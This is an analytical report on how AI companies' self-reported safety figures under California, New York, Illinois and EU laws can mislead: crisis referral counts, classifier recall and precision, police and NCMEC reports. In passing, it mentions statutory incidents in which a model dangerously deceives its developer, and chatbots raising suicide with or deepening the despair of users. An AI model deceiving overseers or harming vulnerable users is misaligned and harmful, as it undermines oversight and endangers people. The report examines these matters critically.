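# Misleading safety metrics in AI companies' mandatory reports to regulators

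## What AI companies must report, and the arithmetic behind the numbers

Several governments now require companies that build or run artificial intelligence (AI) systems to report on their own safety. Some reports go to a regulator and some to the public, and they mostly contain four kinds of figures. A referral count is the number of times a company pointed a user to a crisis service, or reported a user or content to the police or a clearinghouse. Recall is the share of harmful cases that a company's filters catch, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases they flag by mistake. An incident tally is the number of safety failures a company records and reports over a period.

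Regulators, investors and parents judge AI companies by the safety figures they report. But each company also defines the figures, collects the data behind them and writes the report. A company can publish a true number that misleads readers, and it can improve the number without making anyone safer.

### Who must report what

The main American model is California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which became law in September 2025. It covers frontier developers, companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and puts heavier duties on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same thresholds and much of the same wording. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, concludes that the three laws amount in practice to a national standard,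 since developers of the strongest models operate in all three states.

California's SB 243 regulates a different product, the companion chatbot, which people use for personal conversation over long periods. In the European Union, the AI Act binds developers of the largest general-purpose models, and a code of practice sets out how they can comply. The EU's older Digital Services Act covers online platforms, and is included here because it explicitly requires them to report the error rates of their automated systems. The rules below are described as they stood in early December 2026.

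| Law | Who reports | What | To whom | From when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | A transparency report with each new model; critical safety incidents within 15 days; quarterly summaries of risk from internal use | Transparency report on the company's website; the rest to the Office of Emergency Services | January 2026 |
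| California SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | A yearly count of crisis referral notifications, with a description of protocols | Office of Suicide Prevention | 1 July 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California | As in California, but incidents within 72 hours | Company website; a new office in the Department of Financial Services | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit | Company website; the state emergency management agency and the attorney general | 1 January 2027; safety framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
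| EU AI Act and code of practice | Developers of general-purpose models above 10²⁵ operations | Serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | European AI Office | August 2025 for signatories of the code; enforcement from August 2026 |
| EU Digital Services Act | Online platforms and other intermediaries, small firms excepted | Removals, notices, complaints, and error rates of automated moderation | The public | February 2024; earlier for the largest platforms |

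Half of these duties had not begun at that date. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 only on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The engrossed bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, delays the published safety framework and the audit until 2028. It sets no later date for incident reports, so those appear to start when the act takes effect. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories of the European code. A company that declines to sign, as Meta did, must show compliance by other means.

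Few of these laws specify a figure that companies must report, but SB 243 requires operators to state how many crisis referral notifications they issued in the preceding calendar year, according to the text in LegiScan's *CA SB243*. The state office must then post data from the reports on its website, according to *Novel AI Laws Target Companion AI and Mental Health*, by the law firm Epstein Becker Green.

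By contrast, the SB 53 statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, requires a large developer to publish "summaries" of its assessments of catastrophic risk and of their results. It specifies no metric, test or format. The developer can include the summaries in a larger document such as a system card, which companies publish with a new model to describe its tests and safeguards. So when a system card gives a filter's recall as 95%, the company chose to include that figure in the required summary. It also chose the type of harm and the test, and it can leave the figure out next time. Legislative staff noted this before the final vote in their analysis for the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), which says the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". Illinois adds one modest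 requirement, that developers supply the summaries in machine-readable form so that others can more easily verify claims about models.

The California, New York and Illinois laws all define a critical safety incident as, roughly, an event in which a model or its theft causes physical harm, or in which a model deceives its developer in a dangerous way. The company decides whether an event qualifies. The state then reviews the reports and publishes anonymised totals, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. All three states exempt the individual reports from public-records requests, so outside readers will see a total but not the reports behind it.

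### Recall, false-positive rate, precision and prevalence

A classifier is a program that sorts messages or files into categories, such as harmful and harmless. Suppose a company runs one over 10 million conversations, of which 10,000 are harmful and 9,990,000 are harmless. The prevalence, which is the share of all conversations that are harmful, whether or not anyone detects them, is 0.1%. The classifier has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%.

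| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9,000 | 99,900 | 108,900 |
| Not flagged | 1,000 | 9,890,100 | 9,891,100 |
| Total | 10,000 | 9,990,000 | 10,000,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly harmful. In this example it is 9,000 divided by 108,900, or about 8%. Eleven flags in twelve are wrong, and they come from a classifier whose recall and false-positive rate both look respectable. The cause is the sheer size of the harmless group: 1% of nearly ten million is much more than 90% of ten thousand. In general,

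precision = (recall × prevalence) ÷ (recall × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence)).

A classifier's precision depends on its recall, its false-positive rate and the prevalence of harmful conversations among the people who use the product. The same classifier therefore has a different precision when prevalence changes. Suppose a company tests it on a prepared set of 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless conversations, and it catches 4,500 of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 50 of the harmless ones. Its precision on that set is almost 99%. If only 1 in 1,000 conversations in actual use were harmful, the same recall and false-positive rate would give a precision of about 8%, and the company could truthfully report either figure.

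Accuracy, the share of all cases that a program classifies correctly, is even less useful when harm is rare. The classifier in the example scores 99.0%, but a program that never flagged anything would score 99.9%.

Recall can be misleading too, because a company can reach 100% by flagging every message. Most classifiers give each message a score, and the company chooses the threshold above which a message is flagged. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false-positive rate. A reader can learn little from a recall figure without the false-positive rate at the same threshold.

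Recall also takes more work to measure than precision. To estimate precision, a company has its staff review a sample of flagged conversations. To estimate recall, it also has to estimate how many harmful conversations the classifier missed, and those 1,000 are among 9.9 million unflagged ones. A reviewer who read 10,000 unflagged conversations at random would expect to find about one that was harmful. Measuring recall on a prepared test set, where the company already knows the right answers, takes much less work, but the result then depends on who chose the examples and how closely they resemble real use.

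### What a change in a count can mean

Referral counts and incident tallies look simpler than rates. They are harder to interpret, because any count of genuine cases is a product of four factors:

reported cases = volume × prevalence × chance of detection × chance that the company classes a detected case as reportable.

If 0.1% of the same 10 million conversations are harmful, and the company detects 90% of those and classes one in ten detected cases as serious enough to report, it reports 900 cases. If it reports 450 a year later, each row after the first shows figures that would produce that fall.

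| What happened | Volume | Prevalence | Detection | Classed as reportable | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 10 million | 0.1% | 90% | 10% | 900 |
| Half the users left | 5 million | 0.1% | 90% | 10% | 450 |
| Harm became half as common | 10 million | 0.05% | 90% | 10% | 450 |
| Detection got worse | 10 million | 0.1% | 45% | 10% | 450 |
| The company narrowed its definition | 10 million | 0.1% | 90% | 5% | 450 |

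When a reported count halves, only a drop in prevalence means that the product became safer to use. If the count halved because detection got worse, the company now misses more than half of the harm, but the reported figure is the same as if harm had fallen. A higher count can also be misread as more harm. A company that invests in detection will report more cases than a careless rival with the same amount of harm, an effect called surveillance bias. If harm doubles while detection halves, the count does not change.

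A regulator that also asks for volume can divide by it and remove one unknown. Three unknowns remain, and they are not independent. For example, better detection tends to turn up milder cases, and a company will class fewer of those as reportable.

The last factor can be zero even for a widely known event. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not apply to a hack involving OpenAI, so the state's total can omit an incident that was in the newspapers.

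If a company counts flags without checking them, as it may with notifications that software sends automatically, the formula needs another term for the wrong flags. In the example, the company would count 108,900 notifications, including 99,900 for harmless conversations. If its engineers then halved the false-positive rate to 0.5%, the count would drop by 46% to 58,950. The same number of people in trouble would still receive a notification, but a newspaper could cite the official figures to report that the company had nearly halved its help to users in crisis.

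### Misreading, gaming and false statements

That newspaper would be misreading the figure, which means drawing a wrong conclusion from a figure that a company reported honestly. The remedy is to put more information next to the figure, which the company may be willing to supply.

A company games a metric when it acts to improve the reported figure without improving the safety that figure is meant to measure. It might narrow its definition of a reportable case, or tune a classifier to the examples in a known test. Goodhart's law is usually summarized as "a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target." The economist Charles Goodhart's original observation, in 1975, was that a statistical regularity tends to break down once officials use it for control.

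Selective reporting overlaps with gaming but requires no change in conduct. The company reports true results, but picks the results, definitions or periods that make it look best. For example, it might report the 99% precision from the prepared test and omit the 8% from real traffic. Both practices differ from making a false statement, such as reporting a recall of 95% after measuring 90%.

The three state laws, in nearly the same words, prohibit frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or about their management of that risk. They also prohibit large frontier developers from making such a statement about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. Both bans exempt statements that the developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. Kodama and Chen put the maximum penalty in California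 at $1 million per violation, and New York and Illinois allow up to $3 million for repeat violations.

The exception is reasonable because any estimate of recall carries sampling error, and later tests will often revise it. A company that risked a fine with every revision would publish as few numbers as it could. But the exception was added late. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, it was one of a batch of changes to SB 53 made in response to the bill's opponents. The same batch removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and lowered the maximum penalty, which had been $10 million.

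Many figures that are true but selectively reported fall outside the bans because they don't concern catastrophic risk. These laws define that as a foreseeable risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, through a short list of routes such as weapons of mass destruction and autonomous cyberattacks. The recall of a classifier that screens for biological weapons questions concerns catastrophic risk, but a count of crisis referrals generally does not. Anyone who wanted to challenge such a count would have to use consumer protection or other law.

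Even when a metric concerns a subject the law covers, it is unclear whether reporting it selectively breaks the law. A developer might test its weapons classifier on eight sets of prompts and publish only the best result, correctly labelled. A court could find this "misleading", because a half-truth can mislead. The developer would answer that its statement was reasonable, because no rule required the other seven results and it had good technical reasons to prefer the set it chose. That answer might succeed, since the law sets no standard for the disclosure. The attorney general would also have to learn that the other seven results existed. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique from an advocacy group, points out that SB 53 provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers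 and the attorney general's own suspicions.

New York's original RAISE Act dealt with selectively reported figures better than the amended version does. The original, in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), prohibited false or materially misleading "statements or omissions" in the documents it required. It also required developers to keep records of their tests and results detailed enough for a third party to replicate the procedure. The amended text from the New York State Senate (2026) has neither the word "omissions" nor the duty to keep replicable records. Not every change favoured the companies, since the old ban applied only to a developer that acted "knowingly" and the new one lacks that word. Lawmakers can draft a ban on omissions, as in SB 3444, a separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly that would make it a violation to omit a material fact from a certification to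 the attorney general.

Securities law may fill part of the gap. In October 2023, a self-driving car from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, struck a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise publicly suggested that the car had stopped on impact and did not mention the dragging, which it had to describe in reports to regulators. Investors sued, and in March 2025 a federal court allowed key claims to proceed after comparing the public account with the regulatory record. Pao, Brien and Quinn (2026), in *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk*, expect courts to use AI incident reports in the same way. But plaintiffs can't make such a comparison when the company's summary is the only record, as with an unpublished test result.

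### The case for self-reporting

Much of the reason legislators rely on companies' own figures goes back to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group wrote after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, and which took "trust but verify" as its guiding idea. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace on 10 November, explains the reasoning. Policymakers who act before they have enough evidence may entrench bad rules, but waiting for it may leave the public exposed. Companies also hold much of the relevant expertise. The law therefore trusts them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and gives government bodies powers to verify their claims. Some of the people who worked on the Carnegie report are close to the arrangement it describes, though this doesn't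 refute its argument. One of its writers has since joined Anthropic, another now works at the California office that receives the incident reports, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

The point about data is hard to dispute, because only the company has the conversations, the classifier scores and the unreleased model, and a regulator would need all of them to make its own estimate of recall. John Bailey also argues in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a study from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, that mandated transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow.

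Self-reporting also adds little work for large developers, because they were already publishing safety frameworks and system cards voluntarily and the laws let them reuse those documents. It can start sooner than compulsory audits. California's duties took effect about three months after the governor signed SB 53, whereas Illinois allowed eighteen months before its first compulsory audits. The Cruise case suggests that even an unverified report has some value, because it commits a company to an account that others can test later.

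Critics dispute whether the verification will happen. Model Republic's commentary *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* acknowledges that lawmakers had political reasons to build on the industry's existing practice, but objects that the result left both the substance and the checking to the companies. That remains largely true in California. In *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, Moses (2026) describes two newer statutes, one creating a voluntary tier of state-approved auditors and the other a compulsory registry of AI auditors from 2029. Neither requires developers to be audited.

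California's government has since moved towards the critics. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), which the governor's office released on 18 November, recommends that the state rather than the companies set baseline standards, that independent testing be compulsory, and that companies have to report more kinds of incident. The legislature would have to enact most of these proposals. Unless it does so quickly, the first compulsory outside audits under any of the three state laws will be those Illinois requires from January 2028.

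## Crisis referrals by companion chatbots in California

SB 243 requires operators of companion chatbots to report only one number, the yearly count of crisis referral notifications. When a user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm, the operator must show a notification that refers the user to a service such as a suicide hotline. The operator also reports its protocols for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts, and for stopping the chatbot from talking about suicide with users.

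Each count covers the preceding calendar year, so the first reports, in 2027, will cover 2026, which is nearly over. Under the statute, as reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22603*, a report "shall include only the information listed". An operator that wanted to present its number of users or its error rates alongside the count would have to publish them elsewhere.

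### How the other figures dropped out

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243* (2025) analyzes the 3 July 2025 version of Senator Steve Padilla's bill, which would have required operators to report two counts each year: how often they detected suicidal ideation by users, and how often the chatbot itself brought up suicide with a user. That version would also have required regular compliance audits by independent auditors, with the operator publishing a summary of their findings. By 4 September, the referral count had replaced both counts and the audit requirement had been removed. The Assembly passed the bill six days later, according to Plural Policy's *SB 243* (2025).

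Without the number of detections, nobody outside the company can tell whether detection leads to a response. If an operator's software recognises a crisis 5,000 times but a fault stops the notification from appearing in 2,000 of those cases, the operator will report 3,000 referrals, the same number it would report if it had detected 3,000 crises and had no faults.

The deleted count of times the chatbot raised suicide was the only figure about the chatbot's own conduct, which is the subject of many of the lawsuits against these companies. Operators will now describe their safeguards against such conduct without reporting how often the safeguards fail. However, the count might not have distinguished a chatbot that suggested suicide from one that asked a distressed user directly whether they were thinking of it, as a crisis counsellor would.

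Without the audits, no one outside the companies checks these numbers. The committee had argued that audits stop companies from "grading their own homework".

Bennett (2025), in the Assembly floor analysis *SB 243*, notes that amendments "replaced" audits with self-reporting and lost the bill some of its support, but the legislative record contains no explanation for the changes. The most likely explanation is pressure from industry. A coalition led by the trade group TechNet had argued that yearly reports and audits would add significant costs for general-purpose models without making users much safer. That objection appears in an earlier floor analysis, also titled *SB 243* (2025), but not in Bennett's September analysis, which still includes the coalition's other complaints. Cost to the state is a poor explanation because the public health department, which houses the Office of Suicide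 Prevention, had said that its existing staff could collect and publish the data.

The Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, withdrew its support for the bill over the September amendments. It objected that the bill no longer required audits and that the first reports would not come until July 2027, and warned that the weakened bill would give parents "a false sense of protection".

### Two operators with the same count

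Suppose two operators each have 2,000 users who express suicidal thoughts during the year. Each operator shows 2,000 referrals, all to different people.

| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Users at risk | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| At-risk users who saw a referral | 1,800 | 600 |
| At-risk users who saw none | 200 | 1,400 |
| Referrals shown to other users | 200 | 1,400 |
| Recall | 90% | 30% |
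| Precision | 90% | 30% |
| **Referrals reported to the state** | **2,000** | **2,000** |

Operator B misses seven times as many people in danger as operator A, but both report the same number of crisis referrals, and neither has manipulated its count. The totals match because operator B's extra false referrals equal the extra users it misses. The report has no line for false referrals or missed users.

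The July version of the bill would not have distinguished operator A from operator B. If each operator shows a referral whenever its classifier flags a user, both would also have reported 2,000 detections. A competent auditor could have told them apart by reading a sample of flagged conversations, because about nine in ten of A's would be genuine, compared with three in ten of B's. Losing the audits therefore mattered more for this comparison than losing the counts.

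### Choices that move the count

Operators will differ in how they count referrals. The law's text, in AGORA's *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* (2025), describes the notification only as one that refers the user to crisis service providers. A pop-up card with a hotline number plainly qualifies, but it is less clear whether a chatbot reply that suggests calling a helpline does. An operator that counts only cards will report fewer referrals than one that also searches its chatbot's replies for hotline numbers, even if their users see the same advice.

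How often the operator repeats a referral matters more. Suppose a classifier flags 2,000 users, each in three conversations, with five flagged messages per conversation. The operator would report 2,000 referrals if it showed a referral card once per user, 6,000 if it showed one per conversation, and 30,000 if it showed one after every flagged message. The statutory phrase "number of times" suggests counting every card, but the operator still decides how often its software shows one. Fifteen cards may help a user no more than three would, and the user could learn to ignore them.

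Suppose an operator prints a hotline number at the foot of every chat and hosts 5 million chats. It might report 5 million referrals, or it might report none because it reads the law as covering only notifications that appear when a user expresses suicidal thoughts. I doubt many operators would report the 5 million, but the statute doesn't clearly rule it out.

The operator also sets the threshold at which its classifier flags a message. Operators must use "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal ideation, but *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (Future of Privacy Forum, 2025) points out that the law defines neither term. A low threshold is often sensible because an unneeded hotline card only briefly annoys a user, which is far less harmful than a mistaken report to the police, while a missed crisis can end in death. A conscientious operator might therefore accept many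 false referrals to reach a few more people, which would raise its count, but a careless operator with a crude keyword filter could report the same increase.

The total also depends on which products the law covers. The law excludes bots used only for customer service or productivity, some video game characters and some smart speakers. It is less clear whether the law covers a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT. The Assembly committee's 2025 analysis called it essential to include such systems. The committee's later analysis of another bill, *AB 1988* (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026), still treats them as possible companion chatbots, but reads SB 243 as applying only to platforms that offer multiple chatbots. A company with one general assistant could cite that reading and file no report. The law also doesn't specify whether a company with users worldwide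 should count only the referrals it shows in California.

### Rises, falls and the missing denominator

Each of these choices can change from one year to the next, and so can the four factors behind any count: volume, prevalence, detection and classification. Suppose operator B installs a better classifier. It now shows referrals to 1,500 of its 2,000 at-risk users and to only 100 others, so its count falls by 20%, to 1,600. Operator A's classifier gets worse, and A shows referrals to 1,200 at-risk users and 1,300 others, so its count rises by 25%, to 2,500. Anyone who took more referrals as a sign of better protection would wrongly conclude that A had improved and B had got worse.

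A fall in referrals is not a reliable sign of safety either. The count may fall because fewer users are in distress, or because users have learned that mentioning suicide interrupts the conversation and have stopped mentioning it. It can also rise because the chatbot itself harms users. If a new version deepened some users' despair and then showed them a hotline number, the operator would report more referrals because its product had become more dangerous. The count also includes only notifications, so it doesn't measure whether anyone called.

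Referral counts would be easier to interpret if the reports also included the number of users who needed a referral. OpenAI has shown that a company can at least estimate this number. In October 2025, it estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so that is about 1.2 million people a week.

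Over a year, 1.2 million people a week adds up to about 62 million cases, counting a person once for each week in which they show such signs. If a company of that size reported 10 million referrals, it would have responded in at most 16% of those cases, even though 10 million sounds impressive on its own. The share would be lower if some referrals went to people who were not at risk or if some people saw several in the same week.

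Dividing referrals by the number of users at risk gives only the maximum share of those users who could have received one. Operators A and B each showed 2,000 referrals and had 2,000 users at risk, so the maximum is 100% for both, but B reached 30% of its users at risk. A reader would also need to know what share of the referrals went to people at risk.

OpenAI's estimate is self-reported and depends on the company's own classifiers and definitions. OpenAI cautioned that small differences in measurement can change the result considerably because such conversations are so rare. The result also depends on whether users or messages are counted. In the same release, OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thinking, a third of the figure for users, although the message estimate used a broader definition. No California law requires OpenAI to update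 either estimate or requires other companies to produce one. Legislative staff were still relying on OpenAI's voluntary data in April 2026, when the committee's analysis of AB 1988 cited about 560,000 weekly users with possible signs of psychosis or mania.

### What a crude count is still good for

A defender of SB 243 could reply, with some justification, that requiring even a crude count makes operators keep records and doesn't expose anyone's private conversations.

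An operator has to log its crisis referrals to count them, which a small company might not otherwise do. The count can also expose a gross failure. If a companion app with millions of users reported 12 referrals in a year, its crisis protocol would almost certainly be broken or its definition of a referral very strange, and the state would have reason to ask which. SB 243 lets injured users sue for at least $1,000 per violation, and the logs could be evidence in such a case.

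An operator could satisfy the law's record-keeping requirement with a single running total of referrals. The law doesn't require operators to keep the log behind the total, to note which conversations triggered a referral, or to show the log to anyone. The largest companies probably had better records already. In its 2025 analysis, the committee assumed that because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already ran systems to detect self-harm, they also tracked how often those systems raised a flag.

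Privacy is a weak argument for choosing the referral count over the two counts it replaced. Looking for signs of suicidal thinking does raise serious privacy concerns. The Future of Privacy Forum warns that operators may have to monitor conversations, keep the logs and draw sensitive inferences about their users' mental health. But most of that intrusion comes from detection, which SB 243 requires in any case, and reporting a second total would add almost no further intrusion. The two deleted counts were also totals, and the July version of the bill already barred operators from including personal information.

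The argument is stronger against measuring precision or recall, because someone has to read conversations in which people describe wanting to die. But the extra intrusion may be modest, since OpenAI's policy already allows staff to review content that its systems flag, according to the committee's analysis of AB 1988. Reviewing a few hundred conversations, with names removed, would be enough for a rough estimate of precision. Estimating recall would require reading many more.

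### Later bills

In 2026 Assemblymember Gail Pellerin tried to require a more detailed report through her bill AB 1988. The bill concerned "credible crisis expressions", meaning statements that reasonably indicate an intent or desire to harm oneself or others, judged in context and not by keywords alone. After the first such statement, the chatbot would have had to warn the user and display the 988 crisis line. After another within 72 hours, it would have had to stop conversing until a human moderator reviewed the exchange and decided what to do.

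According to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *AB 1988* (2026), operators would have started reporting in 2028 every credible crisis expression they detected, the length and conditions of each pause, and any action they took in response. These reports would have improved on those under SB 243 because a person would have judged each paused conversation. If moderators had ended most pauses immediately because nothing was wrong, the reported actions might have shown that the classifier had low precision, but they would not have revealed the people it missed.

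The bill would also have given operators a reason to detect fewer crises. A hotline card costs an operator almost nothing, but a pause interrupts the product and requires paid staff. An operator could have saved money by raising its detection threshold, and the lower number of crises in its report would have looked like an improvement.

AB 1988 passed two Assembly committees 14–0 and 16–0, according to the Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1988* (2026), and passed the Assembly in May. It then stalled in the Senate, where Pellerin had three committee hearings cancelled in June. The third cancellation was still the last action listed in GovBuddy's *AB 1988* (2026) on 3 July. A cancellation that late in a two-year session usually means that the bill is dead.

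On 10 September Governor Newsom signed a different bill, SB 1119, into law. It is known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI supported it, as Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. According to GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), the law brings back independent audits, but only for child safety. Operators that admit children must have their first audit by 2029 and another every two years, but those with revenue under $500 million are exempt until 2032.

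These auditors will examine the crisis protocol for children, including how the operator tested it, so they could find a classifier as poor as operator B's. The public will see only a high-level summary. The attorney general will receive a fuller one and can obtain the whole report for cause, but must keep it confidential. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026) describes a more open earlier version, with yearly audits, a yearly public report by the attorney general and access to anonymised audit data for researchers. Adam's Law leaves SB 243's reporting duty unchanged, and its audits cover only compliance with Adam's Law itself. Neither law will require anyone to check the first referral counts that operators file in 2027.

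## Reports to police and to the child-abuse clearinghouse

AI companies also report users and content to outside bodies. OpenAI already publishes counts of its reports to the police about users it considers a danger to others, and of its reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearinghouse for suspected child sexual abuse. OpenAI makes the police reports under its own policy, whereas federal law requires the reports to NCMEC.

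### OpenAI's police referrals

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had made "over 200 law enforcement referrals" in the third quarter. As Rijo pointed out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026), the company didn't disclose which countries' police received them, how many led to arrests, how many it had made in earlier quarters, or how many users or conversations they involved. Based on the roughly 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had a year earlier, that would be about one referral for every 4 million users, but nobody outside the company can tell whether that is too few or too many.

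OpenAI also claimed that the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, and linked to two news stories. One was about a cyberstalking case in Florida, and the other was about a farmer in Brazil accused of telling ChatGPT about plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI alerted the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. The farmer, whose lawyer denies his guilt, left custody on 13 August after 54 days. If those dates are right, police arrested him around 20 June, so OpenAI referred him before the third quarter began, and his case isn't one of the 200.

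OpenAI published its police referral policy in *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026). Automated systems flag a conversation, and trained staff read it in context. They escalate the more serious cases for deeper investigation using structured criteria. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". The criteria are flexible, so a user need not have named a target, a method and a time.

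CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to BC mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026) quotes an older, narrower version of the policy, which said OpenAI "may refer" a case involving an imminent threat of "serious physical harm". The April wording drops "may", "serious" and "physical". If staff apply it as written, OpenAI will refer more people even if its users behave as before. Without a figure from before the change, outsiders can't estimate how much of the 200 comes from the new wording.

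### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

Between the two versions, on 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people and then herself in a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia. OpenAI had detected and banned her ChatGPT account the previous June without telling the police, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). About a dozen employees had reviewed the account and some wanted to call the police, but the company's leaders decided against it, according to Wall Street Journal reporting retold in *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* by Edelson, a law firm critical of OpenAI. OpenAI said it had not identified credible or imminent planning, 1News (2026) reported. Van Rootselaar kept using ChatGPT through other accounts, according to the Canadian internet-policy clinic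 CIPPIC.

OpenAI detected this case but decided that it did not meet the company's threshold for referral. A published count of referrals for that quarter would have been lower by one, without showing that OpenAI had considered the case and declined to refer it. The number of cases that staff escalated and the company declined to refer would be more useful. Even that number would not prove the threshold was wrong, since OpenAI may see many similar conversations from people who never hurt anyone.

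OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover the second half of 2026. OpenAI has committed to explaining how it detects and responds to violence, with anonymised examples and "relevant data to support these findings". As Rijo notes, it has not committed to any particular metric, so it could leave the number of referrals out of the first report.

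The first edition will also cover a period in which ChatGPT changed. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) reported that ChatGPT will soon be able to end a conversation when a user fixates on violence. That may prevent harm, but it may also cut the user off before they reveal a plan, so that reviewers have less evidence and the company makes fewer referrals.

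A legal duty to report threats would also change the number of reports companies make to police. In the European Union, Article 18 of the Digital Services Act already requires hosting services to tell the police promptly when they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety, although it's unclear whether a private chatbot conversation counts as hosting. In Canada, CIPPIC has treated the Tumbler Ridge timeline as a problem for policymakers, and a duty to report is one obvious response. The American law on child sexual abuse material gives some idea of how companies behave under such a duty.

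### OpenAI's reports to the clearinghouse

A company that learns of apparent child sexual abuse material on its service must report it to NCMEC's CyberTipline, which makes the reports available to the police. The REPORT Act of 2024 extended this duty to online enticement of children and child sex trafficking. It also raised the maximum fines for companies that knowingly and wilfully fail to report, according to NCMEC's *Spike in online crimes against children a wake up call*.

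OpenAI's figures for the first half of 2024 appear in Briefly's *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*, a summary of a WIRED article. The later figures come from OpenAI's report for 2025 and its web page *Trust & transparency*.

| January to June | Reports to NCMEC | Pieces of content | Pieces per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 947 | 3,252 | 3.4 |
| 2025 | 75,027 | 74,559 | 1.0 |
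| 2026 | 126,597 | 126,226 | 1.0 |

The number of reports rose 79-fold in the first year and by another 69% in the second. OpenAI reports what users upload and request, so a report may concern an old photograph that no AI system made. The figures don't show that abuse on ChatGPT grew 79-fold or that OpenAI's models produced more than 100,000 illegal images.

OpenAI explains in the notes to its 2025 figures that it may file several reports about the same user or piece of content. It also counts supplemental reports, which give NCMEC more information about the worst cases. The same image found in two accounts counts as two pieces of content. The series therefore measures filings and can't be used to determine the number of offenders, victims or distinct images. A company that files follow-up reports on serious cases will have a higher count than one that reports each case only once.

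The last column of the table suggests that OpenAI also changed how it divides content among reports. If it had still put 3.4 pieces in each report, the content it reported in 2025 would have produced about 21,700 reports instead of 75,027. The amount of content rose 23-fold, while the number of reports rose 79-fold. Most likely, OpenAI began to submit a separate report for each file, although the number of pieces per report would also fall if more of the reported users had uploaded only one image.

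The rest of the growth could come from more users, more abuse per user or better detection, and OpenAI publishes no figures that would separate these causes. Its products also changed when it released its video app Sora in September 2025, after the first two periods in the table.

The count may soon fall for equally unclear reasons. In November 2026 OpenAI released a new image classifier, announced in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*. OpenAI estimated that it would flag 48% fewer images than the existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). If OpenAI has been reporting flagged images without much human review, its count could drop by almost half with no loss of protection. A change to ChatGPT could also lower the count: it will respond to attempts to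 find abusive material with a warning and a 24-hour pause, and OpenAI may report users to the authorities after repeated violations.

### Amazon's million reports

Amazon scans public web data for known abuse images before it trains its AI models. The software computes a digital fingerprint, or hash, of each file and compares it with the hashes of known images. Loose matching catches copies that someone has cropped or altered, but it also flags unrelated files. Amazon's AI division filed 30,759 reports in 2024 and 1,098,047 in 2025.

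In July 2025 the New York Times reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in six months, under a headline about AI-generated abuse images flooding the internet. Amazon had filed 380,000 of those reports, none of which, according to Amazon, concerned AI-generated material. In *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, Riana Pfefferkorn attributes the misunderstanding to NCMEC's form, which had a single "Generative AI" checkbox that companies ticked for anything from a newly generated image to an old one found in training data. The misunderstanding lasted until Bloomberg investigated in January 2026, and by then a press release for a Senate bill had repeated it.

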